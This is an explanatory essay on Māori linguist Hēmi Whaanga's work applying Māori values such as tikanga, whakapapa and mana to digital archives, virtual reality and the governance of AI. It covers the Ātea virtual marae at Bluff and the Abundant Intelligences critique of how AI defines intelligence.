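# Hēmi Whaanga on Māori values and the governance of AI

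## Who Hēmi Whaanga is and what the Māori concepts mean

Hēmi Whaanga is a Māori linguist who studies how moving into digital technology affects the language and knowledge of Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand. He is a professor at Massey University and heads its School of Māori Knowledge, Te Pūtahi-a-Toi. He belongs to four tribes, Ngāti Kahungunu through his father and Waitaha, Ngāti Mamoe and Ngāi Tahu through his mother, according to *Professor Hēmi Whaanga*, a profile from DASSH, the Australasian body for deans of arts and humanities. He and Jason Edward Lewis of Concordia University in Montreal direct Abundant Intelligences, a six-year research programme. *Tikanga in technology* (Whaanga, Hudson and Anderson, 2025) describes the programme as an Indigenous-led effort to design AI from Indigenous knowledge systems.

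In a 2020 essay, Whaanga asked whether AI is a new coloniser. According to *This Thinking Life* (2026), Massey University's notice for a June 2026 talk, he now goes further and argues that AI is "not simply biased or misused" but rests on Western ideas that leave out Indigenous ways of knowing. For several years in between, he tried to put Māori protocol into software. His argument relies throughout on a few Māori concepts about who has ties to a thing, who looks after it and who may decide about it. He was working with those concepts in a library well before he wrote about AI.

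### The Pei Jones collection

The library belongs to the University of Waikato, where Whaanga worked before Massey. It holds the papers and treasures of Pei Te Hurinui Jones (1898–1976), a scholar of the Ngāti Maniapoto tribe who recorded the genealogies of the Tainui people and translated three Shakespeare plays into Māori. The collection has some 30,000 to 40,000 pages, along with genealogy scrolls, cloaks, weapons and the ear pendants of chiefs and of the first two Māori kings.

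Before anyone scanned a page, the family and the university had to agree on what kind of gift this was. Whaanga, Bainbridge and colleagues (2015) recount in *He Matapihi Mā Mua, Mō Muri* that Tom Roa, an academic and local elder, set out five Māori terms for exchange, ranging from koha, a gift that may call for an equally formal return, to hoko, barter or sale. The parties settled on takoha, a free gift with looser expectations of return. Under the deed they signed, Jones's son kept ownership and the university became a guardian, with the library responsible for custody and care and the university for insurance.

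The team then arranged the room, as far as its shape allowed, like an ancestral meeting house. The books that Jones consulted stand on the right, the visitors' side, and the treasures lie against the back wall, in the place of chiefs. In the drawers, pendants sit higher or lower according to their owners' descent. The pendant of King Pōtatau lies apart from that of Te Rauparaha, a war leader of the Ngāti Toa tribe, because of the fighting between the two men. A catalogue sorted by subject would lose all this. The team therefore chose display software in which an object's position on the screen carries meaning and a curator can move it, and the touch screen in the room reproduces the drawers as they lie. (The books themselves still follow the Library of Congress classification.)

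The project also used machine learning to restore macrons, the marks over long vowels in written Māori, which the scanning software had dropped. The team trained a naive Bayes classifier on correctly marked texts. This simple statistical program picks the most likely form of each word, and it restored the macrons with more than 99% accuracy. New Zealand's Ministry of Justice adopted it for court proceedings.

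The harder questions went to an advisory group of Jones's family, Māori academics, the library and people with ties to the Māori King movement and the tribes concerned. Its members thought that a digital collection would have a different wairua, or spirit, from the physical one. They wanted families and tribes to control their own knowledge, including the power to mark material for embargo. The system that would let them do so was still unfinished in 2015. In *About this research*, the project's funder, Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga, records one question meant for the group, which was whether showing a genealogy on the internet differs fundamentally from printing it in a book. One practical difference is that a website makes the genealogy available to readers whom the family will never meet, and to any program that copies it.

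Whaanga also saw benefits in the technology. In *He mahi māreikura*, a reflection he wrote alone, Whaanga (2017) credited digital media with creating more ways to preserve and share Māori knowledge. The same year, he co-edited a book on Māori language and technology. Whaanga, Simmonds and Keegan introduce part of it in *Iwi, institutes, societies & community led initiatives*, where they list successes such as the 17,000 pages of Māori-language newspapers that Waikato's computer scientists put online in 2000. They also note that mapping software had served colonisation, that Māori made up less than 2.5% of the country's technology workforce, and that new platforms still operate in colonial conditions. Yet they name AI among the technologies that offer young Māori "enormous" opportunities. The suspicion in the 2020 essay was therefore a stronger form of concerns Whaanga already had, and he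 had built and used these tools himself.

### What the concepts mean

Hirini Moko Mead, of the Ngāti Awa tribe, and Pou Temara, of Tūhoe, are two of the leading authorities on Māori custom. Mead and Temara (2020), in *Statement of Tikanga*, explained that custom to New Zealand's Supreme Court, which had to decide whether the appeal of a convicted man, Peter Ellis, could continue after his death. Doherty, Mead and Temara (2023), in *Tikanga*, written with a third professor, gave a longer account to the Law Commission, which advises the state on law reform. Temara regularly collaborates with Whaanga, so these definitions come partly from someone Whaanga works with.

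Whaanga does not appear to have written a single text that sets the concepts out as rules for regulating AI. The closest is *He Matapihi ki te Mana Raraunga*, a 2017 chapter about big data by Hudson, Anderson and four others, including Whaanga and Temara. It pairs Māori concepts with questions for anyone who wants to reuse a dataset.

Tikanga comes from *tika*, to be right, and means the right Māori way of doing things. Mead and Temara call it law, made up of principles and the practices that carry them out. For instance, close relatives of the dead person do not make speeches at a funeral because, as Doherty and colleagues explain, grief makes a wrong word more likely and a spoken word cannot be taken back. Hudson and colleagues apply *tika* to data by asking how a use adds value to the community, a test that a lawful and technically sound use can still fail.

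Mātauranga Māori is Māori knowledge, including how people make it, test it and pass it on. One of the three professors remembers fetching medicinal plants for his kuia, an old woman of the family whose sight was failing. She told him to introduce himself to the tree first, then name the ailment and the patient, and only then pick. A table of plants and the illnesses they treat would leave out much of what she was teaching. Doherty and colleagues also distinguish mātauranga Māori from the knowledge of a particular iwi, or tribe. They complain that early writers blended the accounts of different tribes into muddled "myths and legends of the Māori". They do not discuss datasets, but the same complaint would seem to apply to a training corpus that pools tribal texts under the single label "Māori".

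Whakapapa is usually translated as genealogy. Literally it means to lay one thing upon another, and it orders events and places as well as ancestors. Māori draw on it when they introduce themselves by naming a mountain, a river, an ancestral canoe and a tribe, so that listeners can find the link to their own. To ask about a thing's whakapapa is to ask whom it is connected to. Hudson and colleagues apply this to data. They treat whakapapa as a sign of a right of access and ask whether a person who wants to use the data already has a relationship with it. An open data licence, by contrast, gives everyone the same permission, whether or not they have such a relationship.

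Kaitiakitanga is guardianship, and the person or group who exercises it is a kaitiaki. A kaitiaki has a duty to look after something on behalf of everyone connected to it, even without holding a title deed to it. In late 2017 a disease was attacking the kauri trees of the Waitākere forest near Auckland, and the tribe Te Kawerau ā Maki, fearing for the trees, judged that central and local government were doing too little about it. The tribe closed the forest with a rāhui, a customary ban on entering or using a place. Walkers generally kept out, partly, Mead and Temara think, because the reason made sense to them. In the 2017 chapter, applying kaitiakitanga to data means asking how those in charge will protect the data from inappropriate use. Other Māori writers have since applied the idea to generative AI. Milne and Kaa, in *When Artificial Intelligence meets Ancestral Intelligence*, ask whether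 Māori are still kaitiaki of their knowledge now that foreign companies hold it and sell access to it.

Mana is authority, standing and reputation. People inherit some of it from their ancestors and gain or lose more by what they do. Doherty and colleagues stress that the collective also grants it to those who maintain its knowledge and practices. After the volcano Whakaari erupted in December 2019, killing at least 18 people, Ngāti Awa and other tribes placed a rāhui, or ban, on all activity in the nearby sea, including swimming, and later narrowed it to fishing and gathering seafood. Beach towns complied in the weeks around Christmas even though it hurt business. Doherty and colleagues argue that a rāhui works only if those who impose it have mana, and that people obeyed this one because Ngāti Awa had it.

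Mana therefore bears on who may make decisions about software. Whaanga and colleagues' article on the Jones collection cites a similar proposal by Alison Stevenson and Samantha Callaghan, to treat control over digitised material as a matter of mana. The 2017 chapter uses the word for the worth of data rather than the authority of people. A dataset has mana if it is a taonga, something treasured, and the tests for that are whether it comes from a Māori source, could support Māori aspirations and has more than one use.

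Tapu is the state of being sacred or restricted, and noa is its counterpart, the state of being ordinary and unrestricted. Mead and Temara illustrate a breach of tapu with a story from Ruatāhuna, in Tūhoe country. A family's dog bit a visiting old woman and drew blood. Because blood is tapu, this was a wrong as well as an injury. The owners gave her a valuable piece of greenstone from their treasure box. She could have claimed much more through muru, a ritual seizure of property, but she accepted the stone and the matter was closed. The chapter on big data applies tapu to how sensitive data are and noa to how accessible they should be. It shows the two as interwoven spirals, since most things are partly tapu and partly noa.

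The dog bite also shows how the concepts depend on one another. The breach of tapu upset the mana of both sides. Through whakapapa it also affected the woman's whole whānau, her extended family, who could have stepped in if the owners had done nothing. The Law Commission also treats the concepts as connected. In a passage that Māori Law Review (2023) reproduces, it describes mana, tapu and noa as norms that regulate relationships, and ties kaitiakitanga closely to mana and kinship. A tribe with a duty to guard its recordings but no authority over the server that stores them has only part of what kaitiakitanga requires.

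The 2017 framework is in some tension with what Mead and Temara told the court, which was that the concepts form an "interconnected matrix" and that no simple English word can translate them. The chapter, which also lists Temara as an author, gives each concept a short question in English. The answers help to rank a dataset as high, medium or low in sensitivity and value. Māori control high-ranked data or share control as partners. For medium-ranked data, whoever holds the data consults or informs them. Low-ranked data may go into the public domain. The chapter acknowledges that the concepts depend on one another but does not explain how to combine the answers, and a set of genealogies could easily be both very useful to a community and very tapu. The research base is also limited. The list of concepts came out of a pilot project by Tiriana Anderson, and the chapter describes the framework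 as the beginning of a process.

Hudson and colleagues are right to worry most about secondary use, where people agree to one use of their data and somebody later links, shares or pools it for another without asking them again. They were not writing about AI, but a company that trains a language model on recordings a family put online for its own members is doing what they describe.

### Variation between tribes and over time

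Mead and Temara hold that the principles of tikanga are common to all Māori, while practice can differ between iwi (tribes), between hapū (the kinship groups within a tribe) and between families. According to Māori Law Review (2024), the traditional stories behind the principles also vary in detail from tribe to tribe but share a fairly constant core. The Jones project encountered this variation when its advisory group proposed the ascent to the highest heaven to fetch the baskets of knowledge as a model for digitisation. Tāwhaki makes the ascent in Tainui tradition, but in other regions it is Tāne, the god of forests and birds. A system that stored one version as the Māori account would be wrong for a good part of the country.

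Practice also changes, often for reasons that people remember. Tūhoe no longer hold pōwhiri, the formal welcome of visitors, at night, because a war party once entered a marae (a kinship group's communal ground and buildings) at dusk and took it. Christianity altered tikanga too, and led to new Māori churches. Some points are still unsettled, such as how distant a relative must be to be allowed to speak at a funeral. In some places three generations of separation are enough. Doherty and colleagues explain such differences by distinguishing the intent of a tikanga, which stays fairly stable, from its performance, which each tribe works out for itself.

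This is awkward for anyone who writes software, because a fixed performance is the easiest thing to program. Developers also have no rulebook to copy, since most tikanga is unwritten practice, and some of it is itself tapu and confined to trained experts. Mead and Temara write that when a new question comes up, people go back to the principles and to how earlier generations handled similar cases. Their own statement began that way. In December 2019 the Solicitor-General invited a group of experts to a wānanga, an intensive gathering for discussion. They spent the first day among themselves and their Māori legal advisers, and the second with the lawyers from both sides of the Ellis case. Some feared that judges would misapply tikanga, but the group eventually agreed that the courts should be able to draw on it, and that death alone did not close the case. Whaanga and Temara later used much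 the same approach to work out what tikanga requires in virtual reality.

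## 2019 to 2024: from the question of colonisation to Māori protocol in software

The question in the title of Whaanga's 2020 essay came from Rangi Mātāmua, a professor known for his work on Māori astronomy. Whaanga had brought together Māori experts in custom and technology to discuss how protocol applies to virtual reality and AI. After they had talked about data sovereignty, racism in algorithms and Māori life-force, Mātāmua asked whether AI was "the new (r)evolution or the new colonizer for Indigenous peoples". Whaanga writes in *AI* that the question caught the attention of everyone in the room. A footnote links the gathering to Ātea, a research project Whaanga led, so the essay and the software grew out of the same conversations.

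### The argument of the essay

Whaanga begins with what Indigenous peoples stand to lose. Families and tribes build up their knowledge over many generations and pass it on by word of mouth, in stories, songs, place names, dances and genealogies. This only works while people speak the language. He argues that globalisation makes cultures and economies more alike, and that Indigenous peoples are especially exposed to it. He cites an estimate that at least half of the world's languages will face extinction by the end of the century. A people that loses its language loses access to its culture, then its identity, and eventually its power. Whaanga asks whether AI will speed up this process but does not answer.

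He then considers what colonisation means. It can mean invading by force, settling among a people to control them, or taking something over for one's own use. Colonisation also works on the mind. Whaanga quotes the philosopher Marcelo Dascal, who held that family, religion, science and the media can pass on a coloniser's habits of thought without any colonial government. He also quotes the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who wrote that economic and political control is never complete until the coloniser controls how people see themselves.

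Whaanga's modern example is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested millions of Facebook profiles without permission and used them for partisan advertising. A whistleblower had already called the firm an example of modern colonialism. Various bodies had drawn up codes for AI in response to such behaviour. Whaanga found that these contained plenty about the common good, fairness, privacy and not giving machines the power to hurt or deceive people, but very little about Indigenous rights. The one exception he names is a report for the Australian Council of Learned Academies, which covered self-determination and Indigenous data sovereignty. He relies on two overview reports and does not list or count the codes he looked at, so his complaint is an informed impression that a proper survey would need to confirm.

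Of these meanings of colonisation, taking something over for one's own use fits AI much better than invading or settling a country, because a company can copy a tribe's recordings, train a model on them and sell the result. Cambridge Analytica is a poor example of this, because it took data from Facebook users of every background and wronged them by ignoring their individual consent. Whaanga sees knowledge as something families and tribes build together, so a better example would be one where every individual clicks "agree" and the group still loses control of what belonged to all of it, such as a grandson uploading his grandmother's recital of the family genealogy.

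The argument about the mind depends on evidence that hardly existed in 2020. AI would colonise in Ngũgĩ's sense if young Māori learned who they are from systems that outsiders built from outsiders' texts. Whaanga, writing more than two years before ChatGPT, gives no example of this.

He also writes that a single paper cannot settle the question, and he leaves it to the generation that grew up with digital technology. In the meantime he wants Indigenous peoples to help set the global principles for AI, and to shape AI so that it serves their languages and knowledge. This is a mild demand. Someone convinced that AI was colonisation in the full sense would probably also want the power to refuse it, which one Māori community did have in Ātea.

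### A test at Bluff

Ātea started with a wish of Rikirangi Gage, a leader of Te Whānau-ā-Apanui. At a workshop run by Science for Technological Innovation (SfTI), a national research programme, he imagined being a hologram in two or three hundred years' time, explaining the star compass to his descendants. According to SfTI's *Ātea*, the project received NZ$4.2 million between 2018 and June 2022. Whaanga and colleagues, in their 2025 report, date it from 2020 to 2024, which seems to include its follow-on work. More than 30 people worked on a digital library, Māori-language software, a virtual marae and the tikanga for all three. Whaanga led the work on tikanga.

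The virtual marae was for people who had moved away. According to SfTI, 80% of people born in Bluff, a small port at the bottom of the South Island, now live elsewhere. The marae there, Te Rau Aroha, is Whaanga's own, according to the University of Otago. Its meeting house, Tahu Pōtiki, has eight walls, each with its own theme and carvings. *Ātea Presence* (Regenbrecht, Park and colleagues, 2022), which Whaanga co-authored, describes twelve nine-foot wooden carvings of female ancestors inside it.

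The chairs of the local marae and rūnanga (the tribal council) first visited the computer laboratory at Otago. Bubba Thompson, the marae's chair, then invited the researchers to come and stay, and to bring their families. Many of them had never been on a marae, although some had lived in New Zealand for years. Thompson wanted them to meet the community and learn its history and genealogy, so that they would feel responsible for what they were about to handle.

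The technologists were keen to scan the meeting house. The council already restricted photography of the ancestors inside, and it had concerns about scanning because the house is tapu. The marae's leaders therefore gave the team a single story to work on, about the navigator Tama Rereti and how the stars came to be in the sky. Whaanga and colleagues say this was a test. If the researchers could understand the story and care for it to the leaders' standard, the two sides could start to talk about the house and its genealogies. The risk was also low because Thompson had already made the story into a book.

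Two of the technologists, Mills and Regenbrecht, who are not Māori, recall in *Respecting and protecting cultural values in an indigenous virtual reality project* that the team made its first recordings in the dining room. From the outset, their rule was that the council's wishes came before the researchers' aims. If the council had any concern, work stopped until the two sides had resolved it.

The leaders eventually agreed to the scan once they understood how the team would use it. The researchers took about 3,000 photographs of the interior and built a three-dimensional model from them. They also recorded two of the marae's elders telling eight stories. Someone wearing a headset can now move around the house, point at a wall and watch an elder explain it. The system belongs to the community and is not open to the public. The researchers ask permission before they show it anywhere new or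 publish anything about it.

The council gave its permission in stages, each time after seeing what the team had done with the previous permission. A consent form would have asked for a yes or no at the start, when the council knew least about the technology. The staged approach is close to the opposite of what Cambridge Analytica did. It is also slow. Regenbrecht and colleagues had been working this way for more than three years when they wrote, and they recommend patience as a principle in its own right. The method also relied on Whaanga's kinship ties to the community, since he led many of the negotiations, so a company that wanted recordings from a hundred marae would struggle to copy it.

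### Shoes, heads and welcomes

People who entered the virtual house often behaved as they would in the real one. Some took off their shoes first. They avoided walking through a recorded elder and stayed until he had finished speaking. Whaanga and colleagues report that others felt uncomfortable when they saw their avatars wearing shoes, which people do not wear in a meeting house. Some wondered whether they should have gone through a pōwhiri, the formal welcome, before their first visit. A master's student, Laurie Lloyd-Jones, has since built a virtual pōwhiri to help people understand the ceremony and feel confident in it. In 2022 the team was still investigating whether a virtual house needs a pōwhiri of its own.

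The recordings show the elders as small coloured cubes, four to eight millimetres across. Studio systems give a far better picture but can take hundreds of hours of specialist work for each minute of film. The team's system needs three off-the-shelf cameras, and trained laypeople can run it. The non-Māori researchers designed it this way so that Māori could record their own stories without them.

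The coarse picture let some viewers see through a storyteller's head, which is sacred to Māori. The engineers might not have predicted this problem. AI could have filled the gaps with invented cubes, but after elders raised questions about who owns a body's image and how to represent a person truthfully, the team chose to show only what the cameras had captured. This is one of the clearest examples in Ātea of Māori values affecting the code itself, since most of the protocol concerned how people behaved around the software.

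Some of the Māori partners also wanted to interact with a recorded storyteller. The team tried a very simple version, in which the figure turns to look at anyone who comes near, and even that was a little frightening. They asked what a truthful representation would be if the person were no longer alive. Thompson, a co-author of the article, has since died, so the question now applies to their own recordings.

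It is harder to say how well the system serves the community. In *Atea Digital Space*, a set of slides from the start of the project, Whaanga (2019) promised that the team would demonstrate and evaluate the system and measure its success. Three years later, Regenbrecht and colleagues conceded that they should have collected more data from users and could report only anecdotes. The most formal evidence comes from *Mixed Reality Co-Design for Indigenous Culture Preservation & Continuation*, by Park, Regenbrecht and colleagues (2022), again including Whaanga. They showed the system to five women at the marae, none of whom had helped design it, and interviewed each for about half an hour.

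All five thought the technology was a good way to pass on knowledge. One explained that in an oral tradition authority comes from the person standing there with mana, and that a headset preserves this better than a written history. Another prediction was that "old school people" would call the technology tapu, but that tikanga would change anyway, because the community had lost so much of its language that it had to try whatever might stop further loss.

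These answers are thoughtful, but two of the system's designers did the interviewing, and at least one of the women had evidently seen earlier versions. The analysis was also rather loose, since four other researchers who sorted the quotations into themes agreed with the lead investigator only 17% to 43% of the time. The group settled the differences by discussion. All five women were at the marae that day, whereas the people the team most wanted to reach live far from it.

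### Access rights and returned recordings

Ātea's digital library took up the Pei Jones project's unfinished problem of how to let families and tribes control their own material. David Bainbridge and Te Taka Keegan, computer scientists at Waikato, led the work. Their team added access rights that follow kinship, so a recording can be open to one whānau, hapū or iwi and closed to others, and a person can belong to several at once. Whaanga and colleagues say this goes beyond what Western content management systems provide. That seems a little generous, since ordinary software can also put one user in several groups, but it is useful that the library's groups are the ones through which Māori already decide who may know what.

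Such a scheme can check whether a woman is on the list for her hapū. Somebody with mana has to settle any dispute about her descent or judge whether she has the standing to hear a particular chant, and then tell the administrator.

The engineers also worked on the "data capsule", an idea from the HathiTrust Research Center in the United States. It lets a computer analyse a text without giving the researcher a copy to read or take away. Ātea looked at extending this to sound and video. In principle, a tribe could then let outsiders analyse its recordings without handing them over, which would directly address the secondary use that Hudson and colleagues worried about in 2017.

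The most tangible result is that a follow-on project returned more than 1,000 audio files to Maniapoto, Jones's tribe. The files are on a secure server and form part of a prototype repository. The team also built an app for describing and cataloguing such material. Whaanga and colleagues do not say who administers the server or who can overrule the administrator.

They do report that Māori speech recognition has become accurate enough to be the cheapest way to transcribe recordings, though they give no error rates. Tribes have noticed, and are digitising their archives partly so that they can build their own language tools. Whaanga asked in 2020 whether AI would hasten the loss of languages. Here it seems to be slowing it, at least where a tribe keeps hold of the recordings and has a say in the tools.

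### Pou Temara's karakia

The Covid pandemic kept people apart and made it urgent to know how tikanga applies online. Whaanga's team held more than ten one-on-one wānanga with Pou Temara, one of the experts who had explained tikanga to the Supreme Court. Temara composed three karakia, or ritual chants, for work with digital technology. The first prepares and clears the digital pathway, the second is for building the technology, and the third is for interacting with the knowledge once it is available. He framed all three with the phrase *haere pai atu, hoki pai mai*, meaning "go safely and return safely".

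The phrase treats a virtual world as a place that people enter and have to come back from, so Temara is concerned with the safety of the person as well as the data. The software does not enforce the karakia, which work on the people who recite them. A developer who does not share the belief could easily skip them or recite them as a formality.

Temara and the researchers also talked about making a digital double of him. The researchers had been thinking about the negative side of the idea, but Whaanga and colleagues write that their view changed when Temara spoke of his grandchildren talking with an avatar, and they began to explore how it might be possible. Gage had imagined something close to this at the start. Whaanga and colleagues do not set out any conditions, such as who would control the double after Temara's death, or say whether it would only replay his words or also generate new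 ones. A generated answer would attach his mana to words he never said, and the team had already refused to let AI fill in missing parts of a storyteller's body.

Whaanga's team intended to turn these conversations into a tikanga framework for virtual spaces. SfTI's *Ending with impact* records a further NZ$1.57 million, up to March 2024, for a project on virtual wānanga to develop it. Whaanga said there that he did not want to wait for the next wave from Silicon Valley and see tikanga become "tokenistic or hybridised". He also complained that people on Zoom look at their phones, when the point of a wānanga is to concentrate on one matter. His team tried five formats, from face-to-face meetings to three-dimensional video with headsets.

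In February 2025 they were still completing the framework with Temara, and it is unclear whether they have published it since. Two Māori frameworks by other people appeared later. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) covers one from Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of a group of iwi leaders on data. Waatea News' *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026) covers another by the technology expert Karaitiana Taiuru. Unless Temara and Whaanga's framework is published, another marae that wants a virtual meeting house cannot look up what they decided about shoes or welcomes.

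### Hudson's model

While Ātea worked on virtual space, Petera Hudson, one of Whaanga's doctoral students, studied AI. In *Whānau identification of mātauranga and tikanga Māori* (2024), he asked which parts of Māori knowledge and custom could inform future AI systems so that they support a family's cultural well-being. He is not the Hudson who led the 2017 chapter on big data. His extended family, of the Whakatōhea tribe, took part in online wānanga and interviews, along with Māori experts and data scientists. Many of his relatives live elsewhere in New Zealand, in Australia or in Europe, and find it hard to keep in touch with one another and with their land.

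The family identified 21 elements that mattered to them, and Hudson grouped these into the five factors of what he calls the Nukutere model: whakapono (integrity), moemoeā (vision), āhurutanga (comfort), whanaungatanga (connections) and koha (change). In places he counts six factors, but he lists only these five. He gives each a short statement. The one for whanaungatanga is that Māori connections to spirit, ancestors, relatives and land through whakapapa are fundamental and "must be acknowledged".

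Hudson writes that the factors could inform algorithms once someone has built them in, but he does not explain how a programmer would do this. The statement about whanaungatanga, for instance, could lead to a rule about who may see a genealogy, a choice of training data, or a line of text on a screen. To test the model, someone would have to pick one of these, build it and find out whether families were better off. None of the five contributions listed in Hudson's concluding chapter is a working algorithm. He calls the model a single building block and suggests that other families repeat the study.

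He answers Mātāmua's question by saying that AI may be both a new form of colonisation and a helpful tool for reviving a culture. He points out that New Zealand's police, prisons and health services already use algorithms, and that Māori are over-represented in adverse statistics, which suggests to him that the algorithms may be flawed and biased. Yet after the online discussions, his family became convinced that AI could help their culture grow, which he considers perhaps the most significant outcome.

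## 2024 to 2026: the argument that AI has too narrow an idea of intelligence

In October 2024 Whaanga and two colleagues published *Abundant intelligences*, a criticism of what AI researchers mean by intelligence (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024). They begin by arguing that AI has "an epistemology problem" rather than an ethics problem. Epistemology is the study of what counts as knowledge and how people come by it. They think adopting better ethical rules will not be enough, because AI grew out of a Western rationalist tradition that leaves out many ways of knowing, and engineers trained in that tradition do not notice the omission.

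Jason Edward Lewis is the paper's lead author and Ceyda Yolgörmez is a postdoctoral fellow in the programme, so not every sentence is Whaanga's. The paper sets out work the team had done for its funding application, according to *Making space for Indigenous AI*, an article in The Eastern Door, a newspaper from the Mohawk territory of Kahnawake. The closest thing to a statement by Whaanga alone is his half-hour webinar of 17 June 2026, but no recording or transcript seems to be public. Massey University's advance notice of the webinar contains the same claim about Western foundations as the paper, which suggests that he still holds it.

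### Intelligence as the property of one agent

The main target is a definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, which says that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals across many different environments. Their mathematical version adds up the reward the agent can expect to collect in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simple environments more weight than complicated ones.

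Lewis and colleagues like part of this, because it makes intelligence depend on how an agent and its surroundings interact. They object that the agent still comes first, complete in itself, and "has" intelligence as a possession. A person is born into a family, a language and a place where much of what counts as acting well is already settled. They make a similar point about a 2016 definition by Stone and others, under which an intelligent entity functions "appropriately and with foresight" in its environment. What is appropriate depends on the community; for example, a good speech by a dead man's brother would be welcome at many funerals but a mistake at a Māori one.

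They then list assumptions that they find throughout computing: that the user is an individual who puts her own well-being first, that culture is a by-product of something more basic, that text can be separated from its context, and that the only useful knowledge is the kind that rational calculation produces. They assert more than they show that computing makes these assumptions, and the list fits some systems better than others. A language model derives a word's meaning from the words around it, so it does have context of a kind. But it usually lacks the context that matters most on a marae, which is who is speaking, to whom and by what right.

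In their account, Indigenous knowledge systems start from relations among people, land and other beings, and treat intelligence as existing in those relations. They quote Leroy Little Bear, a Blackfoot scholar on the team, who compares the human brain to a radio fixed on one station that does not pick up the animals, rocks and trees broadcasting on the others.

A defender of Legg and Hutter could reply that an "environment" can include a whole marae, and that an agent that learned when to keep silent there would score well. This seems right, and it weakens the complaint that their definition ignores social life. But it leaves open who chooses the goals, because the formula treats rewards as part of the environment. In practice, someone chooses those rewards, usually a company deciding what to train a model for. The remaining disagreement is about who may define success, which Māori would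 recognise as a question of mana.

### The history of the definition

Legg and Hutter quoted an earlier definition by Linda Gottfredson, from a 1994 public statement in the *Wall Street Journal*, that described intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. Lewis and colleagues call this fairly standard, if narrow. But the same statement also compared racial groups by IQ, placing Jews and East Asians somewhat above whites, and Black and Hispanic people below them.

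Gottfredson had presented her text as mainstream science. Lewis and colleagues report that she sent it to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed, 48 refused and 31 did not answer. Only ten of the signatories could count as experts in measuring intelligence. Twenty signatories, including Gottfredson, had received money from the Pioneer Fund, the main backer of research meant to prove that Black people are genetically inferior.

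None of this shows that Legg and Hutter's definition is wrong. People can put a concept with an ugly past to decent use, and the 2007 formula contains nothing about race or IQ tests. Lewis and colleagues go too far when they write that the two men's conception "relies heavily" on Gottfredson's. Legg and Hutter said they did not entirely agree with her, and they collected several dozen other definitions.

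The history casts doubt on the word "mainstream", since well under half of the people Gottfredson asked were willing to sign. It also shows how people have used the idea that intelligence is one quantity, which individuals hold in different amounts. Lewis and colleagues draw here on the philosopher Stephen Cave, who traced how colonisers used the idea to justify destroying peoples they thought inferior, and how eugenicists used intelligence tests to decide who should have children. Legg and Hutter's measure also ranks agents from less to more intelligent, which is a reason to be careful about how anyone uses the ranking. The objection about relations does not depend on Gottfredson.

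### What it means to say that AI has a whakapapa

Asking where a definition came from and what it is related to is close to asking about its whakapapa, or genealogy. Other Māori thinkers have asked about the whakapapa of AI itself. *Weaving Potentialities and AI* (Citizen, Herangi and Tawhiao, 2024) is a conversation that grew out of a practical worry. Toni Herangi, an artist, owns an 1898 volume with copies of the Treaty of Waitangi that has been in her family for generations, and the three wondered how to preserve it without putting it online for AI companies to copy.

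Herangi compares AI to a mere, a short hand weapon usually made of stone. The stone already has mauri, or life force. When a carver shapes it and people name it after an ancestor, the ancestor's mauri and mana enter it too, and it becomes something else. She says AI is similar because its wires also come from nature and people have brought it into being. Hollie Tawhiao looks after collections at the University of Waikato's library, which holds Pei Jones's papers. She agrees that AI has mauri and therefore a whakapapa, and quotes another member of their group, Horomona Horo, who traces the mauri in AI to the humans who first set it going.

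This does not imply that AI is conscious. Joe Citizen, the third speaker, who is Pākehā (a New Zealander of European descent), asks whether AI might be a person in the way that the Whanganui River is. Tawhiao thinks it possible, but points out that AI has a different descent from a river. Having mauri does not make AI kin or its potential for Māori unlimited. Māori would have to understand it before deciding.

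The idea has practical consequences because people can trace a line of descent to find where obligations may lie. Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist on the Abundant Intelligences team, traces AI back to the minerals in its hardware and concludes that anyone who forms a relationship with AI also forms one with the land those minerals came from. In *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, Sapignoli and Hudson (2026) describe her argument and some gatherings held in New Zealand in 2020. People in a university meeting room discussed AI's risks and benefits, whereas a group that met while restoring a carved post asked where AI came from and whether any gods were associated with it.

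Whakapapa is easier to apply to a model trained on the recordings of one tribe than to a model trained on much of the internet. The internet-trained model descends in some sense from millions of writers, but a developer who knows this still does not know what to do for any of them.

### Abundance and the six phases

Lewis and colleagues call their alternative "abundance", by which they mean regeneration (leaving more for future generations than one takes), generosity (sharing with the other beings in a place) and reciprocity (recognising that people and those beings have to sustain one another). In Concordia University's *A new research program led by Concordia is Indigenizing artificial intelligence*, Lewis calls the opposite a "scarcity mindset".

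The clearest example comes from the programme's group in Hawai'i. Farmers can already use AI tools to increase their yields, but the group wants a tool that combines soil science with the history of the land and customary ways of caring for it, so that its advice also reflects what people owe the soil. This proposal is more specific than a call for AI to respect Indigenous values, because it would change what the system optimises.

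The work has six phases, which can overlap. In the first, *understand*, researchers listen to the community and learn how its practices hold knowledge. Artists and community members then *imagine* what a system built on that knowledge might do. Knowledge holders and researchers *formalise* the knowledge by putting its main concepts and relationships into a form that a machine can process. The team uses these to *develop* datasets, models and algorithms, then *implements* prototypes, which the knowledge holders test and criticise. Finally, the community *integrates* the tool into its life. The first phase resembles what happened at Bluff, where Ātea's engineers had to learn a story before anyone let them scan the house.

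Two sets of rules govern the data. OCAP, from First Nations in Canada, stands for ownership, control, access and possession. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, and came out of a 2018 workshop in Botswana, according to Sapignoli and Hudson. Maui Hudson, who also led the 2017 chapter on big data, co-wrote CARE. OCAP mostly concerns who holds the data, while CARE also covers who benefits from them.

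Possession may be the hardest of these to achieve. Tawhiao says the Waikato library has moved its data to overseas servers, except for some Māori and sensitive material for which staff managed to get servers in New Zealand. If an institution cannot afford its own servers, a foreign company will hold a tribe's files even when the institution has promised the tribe control.

The New Zealand group is called Hiringa te Mahara. In a 2024 conference paper, *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence*, Whaanga, Witehira and colleagues write that the group's ultimate goal is AI that brings "a more holistic Māori-centric picture" of language, health, well-being and whakapapa to Māori data. They do not describe such a system. One version might link health records that hospitals file under individual patients, so that a hapū could see an illness running through its families. Linking the records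 would also reveal something about cousins who had never agreed to take part.

### Whether machines can hold this knowledge

Lewis and colleagues write that Indigenous knowledge is often held in stories, songs and dances, and that it keeps the complexity of lived experience, whereas Western science works towards simple universal principles. In their third phase, they ask people to turn this knowledge into structured formats. It is hard to see how people could do this without losing some of that complexity.

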